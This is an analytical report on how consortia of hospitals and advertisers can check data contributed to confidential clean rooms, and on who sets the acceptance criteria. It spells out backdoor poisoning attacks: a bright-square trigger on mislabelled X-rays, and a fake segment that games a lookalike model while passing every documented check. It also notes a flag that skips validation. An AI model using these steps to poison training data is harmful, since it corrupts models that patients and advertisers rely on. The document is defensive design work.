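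### What each method would show the five hospitals

The studies above don't compare these methods on the same data, so the table gives a judgement about two possible faults at one hospital. In one, all the hospital's scans are inverted; in the other, 400 pneumonia scans carry the bright square and are labelled "healthy".

| Method | Inverted scans | 400 scans with the square | What the contributor gives up |
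|---|---|---|---|
| 600 random records, seen by an outside radiologist | Obvious | About six in the sample, probably noticed | 600 patients' scans, to one person |
| 20 records that a filter ranks as suspicious | Obvious | Noticed if the filter ranks even a tenth of its suspects correctly | 20 patients' scans, often the most unusual |
| Noisy counts | Found only if someone asks about brightness | Found only if someone asks about that corner | Little about any patient, more about the hospital's totals |
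| Artificial scans | Probably obvious | Probably missing | Little about any patient if epsilon is small, but the images may then be useless |
| A model that reads scans | Found if the question covers it | Found if false alarms are well below 1%, or their rate is known precisely | Little about any patient, more about the hospital's totals |

Reviewing the 20 suspicious records looks like the most efficient check for poison. If only 10 per cent of the filter's top suspects are poisoned, a set of 20 has an 88 per cent chance of including at least one. Poison designed to pass the filter won't be among them, so the hospitals should also review some randomly chosen records, since no attacker can design poison to avoid random selection. If the law forbids showing any real scan to an outsider, artificial scans and noisy counts can reveal a fault that affects much of a contribution, but would probably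 not reveal a backdoor in 1 per cent of it.

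## What deployed clean rooms check

A consortium can use these methods only if its platform can run them, and the five hospitals would probably rent a platform instead of building one. The usual product is a clean room, a commercial service in which organisations run approved computations on one another's data without direct access to it. Some clean rooms run in enclaves. Most of the evidence on how clean rooms check incoming data comes from the vendors' own documentation, which describes what a product offers but not how well a check works or how many customers use it. A product may also have features that its documentation leaves out.

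### How the platforms compare

Many of the documented controls restrict what a query can reveal, not what data a contributor can supply. Microsoft's *Azure Confidential Clean Rooms* describes a service that runs database queries on several parties' data in enclaves. Each contributor lists the columns that queries may read, and a query can require a minimum number of rows in each input. The row minimum would stop a query on a nearly empty upload, but Microsoft presents it as a privacy control. AWS's *Considerations and limitations* lists similar controls for Amazon's clean rooms, including minimum group sizes and differential privacy.

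Some vendors leave contributors to check the quality of their data before uploading it. LiveRamp, whose clean rooms mostly serve advertisers, advises customers to validate their data in their own environment and to record figures such as the number of rows and the earliest and latest dates, so that they can confirm after the upload that everything arrived.

AWS supplies a program that encrypts chosen columns on the contributor's machine. The program needs a schema, but AWS's *(Optional) Create a schema (advanced users)* shows that the schema only specifies which columns to keep, which to encrypt and how to pad them. Its only limit on values is a maximum length for columns with fixed padding. It can't require a phone number to have ten digits, for example, and one number in AWS's sample file has nine. A range check on an encrypted column would have to run before encryption, because afterwards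 the clean room holds only ciphertext for that column.

Most of the platforms let participants run their own code. AWS customers can bring programs written in PySpark, a Python tool for large datasets. Databricks lets each party run scripts that the others have approved. Azure's preview accepts database queries, which could count blanks, duplicates and impossible ages but couldn't train a neural network to look for poisoned data. Customers who want to run other code have to apply to Microsoft.

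Not all of these products use enclaves. Databricks runs its clean rooms in an isolated environment that it manages, and its overview doesn't mention enclaves, so customers apparently have to trust the company. Microsoft describes an enclave version of Habu, a clean room that LiveRamp now owns, but that doesn't show whether LiveRamp uses enclaves today.

Two other enclave products are meant mainly for running models on sensitive data. BeeKeeperAI's EscrowAI brings an outside developer's algorithm to a hospital's records, which the hospital first encrypts on its own machines, according to Microsoft's short overview, *BeeKeeperAI, Inc*. DataEnclave, which VAST Data launched in September 2026, verifies the hardware, software and policies before it decrypts anything, according to Gillin (2026), *Vast Data launches confidential computing service for sensitive workloads*. Neither source mentions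 checks on the data.

The table compares these products with the two kinds of clean room sold by Decentriq, a Swiss company with unusually detailed documentation. "None described" means that the guide or overview doesn't mention the feature, though the product may still have it.

| Platform | Enclave | Checks on incoming data | Where they run | Who gets the failure report | Participants' own code |
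|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decentriq, advertising | Yes | Format, blanks, duplicates, size, summary statistics | Browser, then again on the platform | Contributor | None described |
| Decentriq, general analysis | Yes | Types, blanks, numeric ranges, duplicates; nothing for images | Contributor's machine, then the enclave | Contributor | Python, R, SQL |
| Azure (preview) | Yes | Minimum number of rows | Enclave | Not described | SQL |
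| AWS | Not stated | Maximum length of padded values | Contributor's machine | Contributor | SQL, PySpark |
| EscrowAI | Yes | None described | – | – | The developer's algorithm |
| VAST DataEnclave | Yes | None described | – | – | None described |
| Databricks | None mentioned | None described, but the parties see one another's column names and types | – | – | Approved scripts |
| LiveRamp | Habu had an enclave version | Advice to check before connecting | Contributor's own systems | Contributor | SQL |

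The vendors that check incoming data check only its format and leave customers to verify its accuracy. Decentriq's guides and the Databricks and Azure overviews describe no filter for poisoned data or wrong labels. A vendor that had built such a filter would probably advertise it, but one could exist without appearing in these documents.

Two vendors explicitly state limits. Microsoft tells customers not to use the Azure preview for personal data or in production, so the hospitals can't put patient records in it yet. Files such as images get no validation, according to an older Decentriq guide. Google and Opaque also sell enclave platforms, and their checks may differ.

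### A malformed file in Decentriq's clean room

Decentriq's most detailed rules are for advertising. A publisher, such as a news site, and an advertiser use the clean room to find which people they have in common without exchanging lists. The publisher supplies up to four datasets. The first lists identifiers, such as scrambled email addresses, and the second assigns each reader to segments such as "News_Reader". The third holds ages and genders, and the fourth holds lists of numbers that describe each reader for a machine-learning model. The last two are optional in most cases.

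The publisher first loads these datasets into a Datalab, a separate workspace for validation. Decentriq's *Input datasets* sets out the checks there:

1. **The file.** The program works out the file type from the content, not the name, and rejects anything it can't read.
2. **Each row.** A row must have the right number of columns, no blanks in required columns, and values of the declared type. The program drops rows that fail.
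3. **The whole table.** Some combinations of values, such as a user and a segment, must be unique. The program keeps the first copy and drops the rest. The dataset fails if no valid rows remain or if it is too large, which for segments means over 600 gigabytes.

Suppose a publisher's segments file starts with these seven rows:

| Row | User | Segment | Extra column | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
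| 1 | userId | segment | | Kept |
| 2 | a17 | News_Reader | | Kept |
| 3 | a17 | News_Reader | | Dropped as a duplicate |
| 4 | b52 | | | Dropped for a missing value |
| 5 | c08 | Sports_Fan | 2026 | Dropped for the number of columns |
| 6 | c08 | Sports_Fan | | Kept |
| 7 | d33 | Sports Fan | | Kept |

The program finds three faults and misses two that anyone who opened the file would notice. Row 1 is a header that the publisher forgot to delete. In a file that contains only text, a header looks like any other record, so the clean room counts "userId" as a reader. Row 7 has a space where row 6 has an underscore, so the program treats "Sports Fan" as a new segment.

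The file still passes, because the rules don't limit the share of rows the program may drop. Under the documented rules, a dataset with one valid row out of 40,000 would pass, although the Datalab also shows warnings about data quality. Decentriq does use such a limit elsewhere. According to its *Release notes* (2026), an export of identifiers to Meta's advertising system fails if Meta rejects more than 25 per cent of them.

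The hospitals would need a similar limit, since invalid rows are rarely a random sample. If one ward's computers wrote dates in a different format, the program might drop all of that ward's records and accept the rest. The model would then learn nothing from that ward's patients, and the other four hospitals might not know they were missing.

The publisher gets a report that counts the invalid rows for each reason and gives the row and column of up to 500 errors. Decentriq's *Using a Datalab* states that the company never shares these reports, but suggests that a publisher who is stuck should paste the contents into an email to the support team. The guides don't state whether the advertiser learns how many rows the program dropped.

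The Datalab also computes summary statistics, such as the number of distinct identifiers, the number of readers in each segment and the mix of ages. These can reveal faults that don't show up in any single row. If 40 per cent of readers belong to "Sports_Fan" one month and 4 per cent the next, the export is probably faulty. The platform offered much less when *Product Update* (Sturzenegger, 2021) announced a preview on the contributor's own machine and a display of the row count and file size.

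People still have to interpret the statistics, and Decentriq strongly advises publishers to review them with one of its experts. Decentriq's *Getting started with Datalabs* explains that the company receives the aggregated figures by default, but customers can opt out. Since September 2026, an AI model has also commented on the combined statistics in advertising clean rooms. It is meant to suggest groups of readers to target, not to look for bad data.

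### A poisoned file that breaks no rule

The advertising clean room can train a "lookalike" model, which finds readers who resemble the advertiser's customers. Decentriq's *Audiences* describes the training. The program labels readers on the advertiser's list as positive and a random sample of about as many other readers as negative. It trains the model on 90 per cent of these readers to predict the label from each reader's segments, then tests it on the other 10 per cent. Training requires at least 100 readers who match the list, and between 10 and 2,000 segments.

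Suppose a dishonest publisher wants the advertiser to pay for showing ads to 10,000 fake readers. The publisher has 5 million readers, 5,000 of whom are the advertiser's customers. It can recognise 500 of these customers because they once clicked on the advertiser's ads. It invents a segment called "Weekend_Planner" and puts the 500 customers and the 10,000 fakes in it.

All 500 of those customers go into the labelled data, but only about 10 of the fakes do, because the program samples 5,000 of the nearly 5 million other readers. In these data, 98 per cent of the readers in "Weekend_Planner" are customers, so the model should learn that the segment is a strong sign of a customer. When it then scores all 5 million readers, the segment works like a backdoor trigger, and the 10,000 fakes should rank near the top.

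The file passes every check. Each row has two columns and no blanks, no user-segment pair appears twice, and the segment's name is under the 128-character limit. The summary statistics list "Weekend_Planner" as one more segment, with 0.2 per cent of the readers.

The test on the other 10 per cent doesn't help, because those readers come from the same data. They include about 50 of the marked customers and one fake, so the new segment makes the model perform better on the test. Decentriq reports the result as a quality score out of 10, but warns customers not to compare scores between clean rooms or publishers, so the advertiser can't tell whether a score is suspiciously high.

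Nobody seems to have tried this attack on the platform, and it might work less well than calculated. The advertiser might also catch it later, when thousands of people see its ads and none buys anything.

### What a dishonest contributor can skip

A publisher can avoid the browser checks by uploading its data another way, but the Datalab also runs the same checks.

The Datalab's own result is easier to bypass. Decentriq's *Data* explains that, on the website, a clean room accepts only a validated Datalab. A publisher that uses the Python interface can override this by adding "force=True" to a single command, which "skips validation entirely", according to Decentriq's *Provisioning Datalabs to a Media DCR* (DCR stands for data clean room). Decentriq added the option in August 2026 for publishers who know that their data are correct despite a failed check, and it warns that invalid data can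 produce wrong results. The guides don't specify whether the advertiser finds out.

The publisher can also loosen the rules beforehand, since it configures the Datalab. One setting in the Decentriq software stops the program from dropping invalid rows. Another sets the type of each identifier. The program accepts only valid hashes in a column declared as "hashed email", but almost any text in one declared as "string". The advertiser has some protection, because the identifier that links the two parties' data must have the type set for the clean room.

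An older design, in Decentriq's *Python SDK*, gave contributors less freedom to avoid the check. They could upload a table without triggering it, but later queries were supposed to read the table through the checking program rather than directly from the upload, so contributors could only delay the check. This would suit the hospitals better than a separate verdict that somebody can override. Their agreed code should test the records and pass them straight to the training program, with no other route from the upload to the model.

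The publisher with the fake readers needs none of these tricks, because its file is valid.

### What the hospitals could build

The five hospitals would use Decentriq's clean room for general analysis. Whoever sets it up defines the columns of each table. According to Decentriq's *Creating an Advanced Analytics DCR*, the website lets them set each column's name and data type, whether blanks are allowed and whether values must be unique. Decentriq's Python interface also lets them set numeric ranges and require combinations of columns to be unique. The hospitals could therefore require heights between 120 and 220 centimetres and a different number for every patient. In this clean room, dropping invalid rows is optional and off by default.

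Decentriq's *Upload a table dataset* describes what a hospital would do next:

1. It selects a file and states whether the first row is a header.
2. It matches its own columns to the agreed ones.
3. It repairs values of the wrong type or drops the rows that contain them. It can't continue until none are left.
4. The program encrypts the table on the hospital's machine and uploads it. The platform then validates the table again and returns a report of any errors.

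Staff can look at their own data throughout the first three steps, so this is the best time to catch honest mistakes. Columns are easy to mix up in step 2 because, by default, the program matches them by order. If a hospital's file lists weight before height, the two will be swapped. The type check won't catch this because both are numbers. A range check that rejects heights below 120 centimeters would, because most patients weigh less than 120 kilograms.

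These checks cover only the table of ages, heights, weights and diagnoses. The X-rays would have to go in as ordinary files, which Decentriq doesn't validate. The bright-square backdoor would go undetected, because "healthy" is a valid entry in the diagnosis column and no built-in check examines the scans.

The hospitals would have to add their own test for that. The clean room runs Python scripts, so they could include a filter such as spectral signatures and have the training script read only the records that pass. It would be best to add the filter before the clean room opens. Participants can propose new scripts later, but according to Decentriq's *Data owner guide*, the owner of any dataset involved can reject them, so the hostile hospital could refuse a test of its own data.

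The person who sets up the clean room can try the filter on sample data before anyone else joins. By default, the platform tests scripts on empty files, which can show that the filter starts but not that it finds anything.

Two settings could let a blind check leak data. One gives a Python script internet access, either to a list of sites or to all of them. Every participant can see this setting, and the platform records which sites the script contacted, but a check that needs to release only a verdict shouldn't have internet access. The other setting, which is off by default, releases a script's log when the script fails. Scripts often print the value that made them crash, which could be part of a patient's record.

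**Previews.** The platform can also support limited human review through a function that shows part of a result, up to a fixed number of bytes. If a table row takes 100 bytes, a limit of 60,000 bytes would show a reviewer 600 patients' ages, heights, weights and diagnoses. The same limit would cover less than 1 per cent of one 10-megabyte X-ray, so reviewing 600 X-rays would need a limit of 6 gigabytes. The byte limit controls only how much the reviewer sees, so the hospitals' script would have to draw the records at random.

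Another function uses differential privacy to produce an artificial copy of a table, and the hospitals can choose epsilon. According to Decentriq, the platform also writes a report comparing the copy with the original. A radiologist could use this to spot a hospital with an implausible mix of ages or diagnoses. However, the function works only on tables, so it wouldn't reveal a scan with inverted brightness. An optional setting adds statistics from the original data to the output. The hospitals should probably leave that setting off, or at least find out first whether those statistics have noise added.

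## Who sets the acceptance criteria

A clean room runs the tests its customers give it, so someone has to choose the tests and decide what counts as a pass. Chang and colleagues know of no systematic way to identify the necessary tests, and they add that privacy isn't the cause. People who can read every record of a clinical trial have no such method either. Whoever sets the criteria therefore has to use judgement, and some contributors will benefit more than others from the result.

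### The model's owner or the contributors decide

In the simplest arrangement, the party that owns the model writes the specification. BeeKeeperAI's *Rethinking Data Access* (2022) describes this arrangement on the company's EscrowAI platform. A developer who wants to try an algorithm on patient records sends the hospital a data specification, and the hospital prepares a matching dataset. The algorithm then runs on that dataset in the enclave. Only a performance report and a summary of the metadata leave the enclave, and the hospital has to approve them first.

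According to *BeeKeeperAI*, by the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a US group, the developer and the hospital approve a document that sets out the model, the data specification, the required outputs and any conflicts of interest. The developer is responsible for the requirements, and the hospital attests that its own data meet them. CHAI also says the platform ensures that data are accurate, complete and not selectively chosen, but it certifies the platform, not the datasets.

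The conflict-of-interest rules forbid withholding unfavourable data or paying for a favourable result. If BeeKeeperAI fails to enforce them, it gets a written warning, then a three-month suspension, then removal for at least a year. These penalties apply to the platform, not to a hospital that supplies bad data. CHAI discloses that Mount Sinai's medical school, one of the platform's users, is also an investor in BeeKeeperAI.

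Self-attestation is fairly safe when a hospital only tests somebody else's model, because it has little to gain from spoiling the test. It is less safe when the five hospitals train a model together, because a hostile hospital would attest that its own poisoned data was acceptable.

In Azure's preview, according to Microsoft, every contributor whose dataset a query refers to must approve the query before it runs, so each has a veto. The other contributors also review the minimum row counts that the query's author sets. The service keeps a tamper-resistant audit trail of important events, using the Confidential Consortium Framework, Microsoft's open-source software for shared records inside enclaves.

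Chang and colleagues consider it important that a hospital can veto a test that would expose its patients. The hostile hospital can give the same reason for vetoing a test for poisoned data. The others could then exclude its data, since a query that doesn't use them doesn't need its approval.

### A common protocol or an outside certifier

MELLODDY, a European project that ran from 2019 to 2022, used a shared protocol for preparing data. Ten drug companies, including AstraZeneca, Bayer and Novartis, jointly trained a model to predict how molecules behave in laboratory tests. They used federated training, in which each company keeps its data on its own servers and shares only model updates, instead of pooling the data in an enclave.

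Each company ran the same program, MELLODDY-TUNER, on its own data. The program put every molecule's structure in a standard form, converted the structures into lists of numbers, turned measurements into labels and dropped laboratory tests with too few results. It also assigned molecules to training and test sets by their structure, so that a molecule held by two companies was in the same set at both.

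The companies shared the lower layers of the model, and each kept a private final layer for its own laboratory tests, so they didn't have to agree on what every label meant. The hospitals, which disagree over whether a small patch in one lung counts as pneumonia, could do the same. Each would keep its own definition and final layer, but they would end up with five slightly different models instead of one.

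More recent pharmaceutical projects also use federated training. In 2025 AbbVie, Johnson & Johnson and other companies in the AI Structural Biology consortium began adapting a model that predicts how drug molecules attach to proteins. Eli Lilly's TuneLab, launched the same year, gives smaller companies access to Lilly's models and uses federated training to learn from their data. A preparation protocol works equally well with an enclave, and the enclave could also prove that each member ran the agreed program.

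The fourth arrangement brings in an outside body. In *Institutionalizing Trust in Data Exchange*, Mano, Sugiyama and Hayashi (2026) describe the Data Credit Guarantee Organization, a proposed Japanese certifier supported by a Cabinet Office programme. It would verify who supplies a dataset, whether anyone has altered it, what a buyer may do with it, and what has happened to it since collection. Mano and colleagues say it could not guarantee that the data match reality or suit a particular purpose. Like a published hash, the certificate wouldn't reveal bright squares that the hostile hospital had painted beforehand.

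The simulated market had 100 sellers, 30 per cent of them fraudulent, and 200 buyers. Adding a certifier cut the fraudulent share of purchased data from 29.7 per cent to 0.1 per cent, assuming that inspection catches 90 per cent of fraudulent sales. Even without inspection, the share was only 1.4 per cent, but this assumes that buyers notice 30 per cent of frauds afterwards and share a blacklist. A backdoor that nobody notices before or after the sale would escape both inspection and the blacklist.

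Certification could also drive out small suppliers. When joining was voluntary, certified honest sellers earned 0.99 per round, in units where good data are worth 1 to a buyer. Honest sellers without a certificate earned 0.03, but would have earned 0.40 in a market with no certifier. When the fee was quadrupled, certified sellers earned slightly less than they would have without the scheme, but membership didn't fall because sellers who left would have lost nearly all their sales.

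A certifier could instead rely on a supplier's reputation, but *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* (Wu and Konstantinidis, 2025) finds that existing reputation systems mostly rate participants' behavior and overlook the quality of the data they share.

### Fixing the rules in a signed plan

Whichever arrangement the hospitals choose, they need to write the acceptance criteria in a form that an enclave can enforce. They can do this with a signed plan, a program that specifies which inputs it may read, which steps it runs and which outputs it may release. For steps in ordinary code, the parties sign the code itself. If a language model reads the records, they sign the exact model and prompt, because rewording the prompt can change the answer. The enclave does not run a plan that lacks a signature.

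The hospitals' plan might look like this:

- **Inputs:** the sealed contributions, each identified by its hash, and one public X-ray collection.
- **Steps:** check the columns and ranges, remove duplicates, train a small network, score every scan with a filter, and count the scans above a fixed score in each contribution.
- **Outputs:** one verdict for each hospital, which only that hospital receives, and a signal to start training if enough contributions pass.

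The plan should also specify what happens after a rejection, including who may appeal and how often. If the hospitals leave this undecided, they will have to negotiate it after everyone knows whose data was rejected.

A hospital can sign the plan without understanding how it would behave on records nobody has seen. Reading the code helps only partly, so the hospitals should first run it on public scans and on copies of those scans in which they have deliberately planted faults and poison. They should also include scans from unusual patients.

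### A threshold that rejects the wrong hospital

Suppose a rural clinic with 4,000 records joins the five hospitals. Its patients and its X-ray machine are older than those at the hospitals. One of the five hospitals has planted 400 poisoned scans among its 40,000.

The hospitals have to choose between two settings for the filter. The strict one flags 90 per cent of poisoned scans and 0.5 per cent of the hospitals' ordinary ones. The lenient one flags 30 per cent and 0.1 per cent respectively. A contribution fails if the filter flags more than 1 per cent of it. The clinic's scans are unusual, so the filter flags 6 per cent of them at the strict setting and 0.9 per cent at the lenient one.

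| Contributor | Flagged, strict | Verdict | Flagged, lenient | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each honest hospital | 200 (0.5%) | Accept | 40 (0.1%) | Accept |
| Hostile hospital | 558 (1.4%) | Reject | 160 (0.4%) | Accept |
| Rural clinic | 240 (6%) | Reject | 36 (0.9%) | Accept |

These rates are invented to illustrate a real problem. At both settings, a larger share of the clinic's scans is flagged than of the attacker's, so no limit on that share can admit the clinic and keep the attacker out. A limit of 300 flagged scans would happen to work here, but a clinic with 12,000 such patients would have 720 flagged scans at the strict setting and fail.

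The outcome then depends on who decides:

| Who sets the limit | What happens to the clinic | What happens to the hostile hospital |
|---|---|---|
| A company that will own the model | Gets in if the company wants rural customers | Gets in if hospitals attest to their own data |
| All six, each with a veto | Can block the strict setting | Can block it too |
| A majority of the six | The four honest hospitals can outvote it | They can outvote it too |
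| A protocol written before the clinic joined | Fails, unless the authors thought of patients like these | Fails, unless it adapts its poison |
| An outside certifier | Can prove that its patients exist, if it can pay | Gets the same certificate if its poison came first |

The clinic and the hostile hospital would both vote against the strict setting, so opposing a strict test is poor evidence of bad faith. The four honest hospitals have good reason to vote for it, because they get a safer model and only 4,000 of the 44,000 records it removes come from an honest contributor. The clinic's patients are harmed most, particularly if the clinic later uses a model trained on nobody like them.

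I think a veto on the original plan and a majority vote on individual appeals would be a sensible compromise. The clinic could refuse to join under rules it was bound to fail, and the hostile hospital couldn't block a decision about its own data. But a veto can also prevent any agreement, which would leave every party without a model.

### Appeals when nobody may see the evidence

A wrongly rejected contributor can't always produce evidence to clear itself. For example, a filter may flag a clinic's scans because its patients differ from those at the other hospitals. The clinic can show that its patients are real, but they do differ, and it can't dispute the comparison without seeing the other hospitals' scans.

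A signed plan can still allow some appeals. In the easiest kind, the contributor corrects a fault and the enclave repeats the check. That helps a hospital that recorded heights in inches, but not the clinic, because its data has no fault to correct.

Another kind uses a second test that everyone agreed on beforehand. For instance, the program could cover the same small patch of every flagged scan, score the scans again, and repeat this for each patch in turn. If a bright square caused the flags, covering it should make most of them disappear. If older patients' lungs caused them, no single patch should matter so much. This method is an untested suggestion. A trigger blended across the whole image would pass, and a harmless mark from the clinic's machine could fail.

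The clinic could also ask an outside radiologist to review 30 of its 240 flagged scans, chosen at random by the enclave. If 24 or more of the 240 were visibly poisoned, the sample would include at least one of them about 97 per cent of the time, but the radiologist would probably miss clean-label poison. Thirty patients would also lose some privacy to settle a dispute they know nothing about.

Every appeal gives the contributor another answer from the filter, so it should count towards the limit on attempts. The enclave could record each appeal and its result, without any patient data, in a log that all the contributors can read. A poisoner who kept adjusting its data until they passed would leave a string of rejections in the log, while an honest clinic might appear there once or twice.

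If the appeal doesn't settle the matter, the hospitals could compromise by training one model with the clinic's records and one without, and letting only the clinic use the first. A backdoor in the clinic's data would still put the clinic's patients at risk, but not the other hospitals' patients.

### Secret tests and late changes

If the hospitals publish their tests, the clinic can discover before it joins that its patients' records will fail, and it can object. But a poisoner can also use the published tests to practise getting bad data past them. Chang and colleagues prevent this by revealing the tests only after everyone has loaded their data, but the clinic then learns the limit too late to negotiate and can only withdraw.

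Each hospital could instead bring its own secret test, which may read the pool but release only a single bit. A poisoner would then face several unknown tests. But limiting the output to one bit doesn't limit what that bit can mean. One hospital could write a test that always rejects the clinic because the two compete for patients. Another could use its bit to learn whether a certain politician appears in the records. Someone all the hospitals trust would have to read each secret test before it runs.

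It seems better to publish the code and hide only a number, such as the exact score above which the filter flags a scan. The hospitals would know the range, and an outside party would pick the number. Before anyone seals their data, that party would publish a hash of the number joined to a long random string. Without the string, anyone could hash every possible number and find the match. After training, the outside party would reveal the number and the string so that everyone could confirm the number had not changed. The hospitals would need a new number for the next round.

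Hospitals may have good reasons to change the criteria midway, for instance if the program crashes on a valid file. Changing a limit after the verdicts is much more dangerous. Suppose the hospitals want the clinic's data and raise the limit from 1 to 6 per cent. The clinic now passes, but so does the hostile hospital with its 1.4 per cent. A majority could also lower a limit to get rid of a particular member.

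Nobody can quietly make such a change to a signed plan, because the new plan has a different hash and needs new signatures. The hospitals should then run the new plan on every contribution, including those that had already passed. Chang and colleagues' rule that a rerun must use the same data should apply too, so that nobody can use the first verdict to improve their poisoned data.

### Legal duties in December 2026

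The hospitals aren't entirely free to choose their criteria, because some laws set requirements for data quality. Those laws don't discuss blind checks, so whether one could satisfy them is mostly a matter of inference.

**The EU AI Act.** The European Commission's *Article 10* gives the current rules on training, validation and testing data for high-risk AI systems. The data must be relevant to the system's purpose, representative enough for it and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. Developers must also attend to the data's origin, how people labelled and cleaned them, possible biases and any gaps.

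These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products listed in Annex I. A pneumonia detector would probably count as a medical device and get the later date. If it is on the market before then, the duties apply only after a significant change to its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

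The law sets no numerical pass mark. A developer that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one such standard so far, on quality management. The others are still in development.

Article 10 supports the rural clinic's case. Datasets can meet its requirements individually or in combination, so the clinic's records don't have to resemble everyone else's. The data must also reflect the setting in which people will use the system, as far as the system's purpose requires. This suggests that if the hospitals intend the model for rural clinics, filtering out rural patients could itself breach the article.

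A blind check could probably provide part of the evidence for compliance. It can count blanks and duplicates, measure how well the pool covers each age group, and compare error rates between groups. Attestation can prove that it did so. The check can't show where the records came from or why the designers made their choices, so each hospital would have to document those separately. A regulator might also ask why nobody looked at a sample. The amended Act lets developers use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect bias when this is strictly necessary and they apply safeguards, and an enclave seems a suitable place to do this.

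*Regulation (EU) 2025/327 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) sets up the European Health Data Space, a system for reusing health records, for example in research. The system includes a "data quality and utility label". The law's definition, as quoted in Wilińska's *The Data Quality Framework and Its Practical Impact on Data Quality*, is that the label is a diagram with a scale, and it describes a dataset without passing or failing it.

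CORDIS's *Quality, Utility and Maturity Measured* reports on QUANTUM, the EU project developing the label, and presents labelling as a duty of whoever holds the data. The final law makes labelling compulsory only for datasets collected or processed with public funding, and optional for others. The rules on reuse mostly apply from March 2029, so the hospitals do not yet have to label their data.

A blind check could compute some of what the label covers, such as completeness, uniqueness and the range of patients, but it couldn't write the documentation or assess how a hospital manages its data. *Proposal Design of a Fitness‑for‑Purpose (F4P) Mechanism for HealthData@EU* (2026) suggests adding scores from people who have used a dataset for a specific purpose. That could help the hospitals, because records good enough for counting pneumonia cases may be too poorly labelled for training a model.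 However, the scores would be available only after somebody had used the data.

The GDPR, the EU's general privacy law, already applies. Its accuracy principle requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date. They must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct, without delay, data that are inaccurate for the purpose at hand. Chang and colleagues interpret the GDPR more broadly, as making organisations liable for their models' errors and bias, but the accuracy principle itself concerns personal data.

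A blind check could count as one reasonable step, but simply rejecting a record probably wouldn't be enough. If the enclave detects that a patient's weight is wrong and drops the record from training, the error stays in the hospital's own files. The hospital can correct it only if the enclave reports which record failed. Detailed reports to each hospital about its own data would therefore serve the accuracy principle better, but they are less secure than short answers. The hospitals can avoid much of this conflict by checking their own records before they seal them.

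In May 2025 the US National Security Agency and other agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain published *AI Data Security*. This non-binding guidance recommends using reliable sources, tracking where data came from, protecting the data with hashes and digital signatures, processing it on trusted infrastructure, and looking for malicious or inaccurate material before training.

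Sealed contributions and attestation should meet the advice on hashes and infrastructure well. A blind check can also look for malicious material, but with the same gaps that appeared in the filter experiments. Tracking the data's origin has to begin earlier, at the X-ray machine. If each machine signed its scans as it made them, the enclave could verify the signatures and reject any scan that someone had altered afterwards, including one with a painted square. The false labels would still need a separate check, because a doctor or clerk adds labels after the machine has signed the scan.
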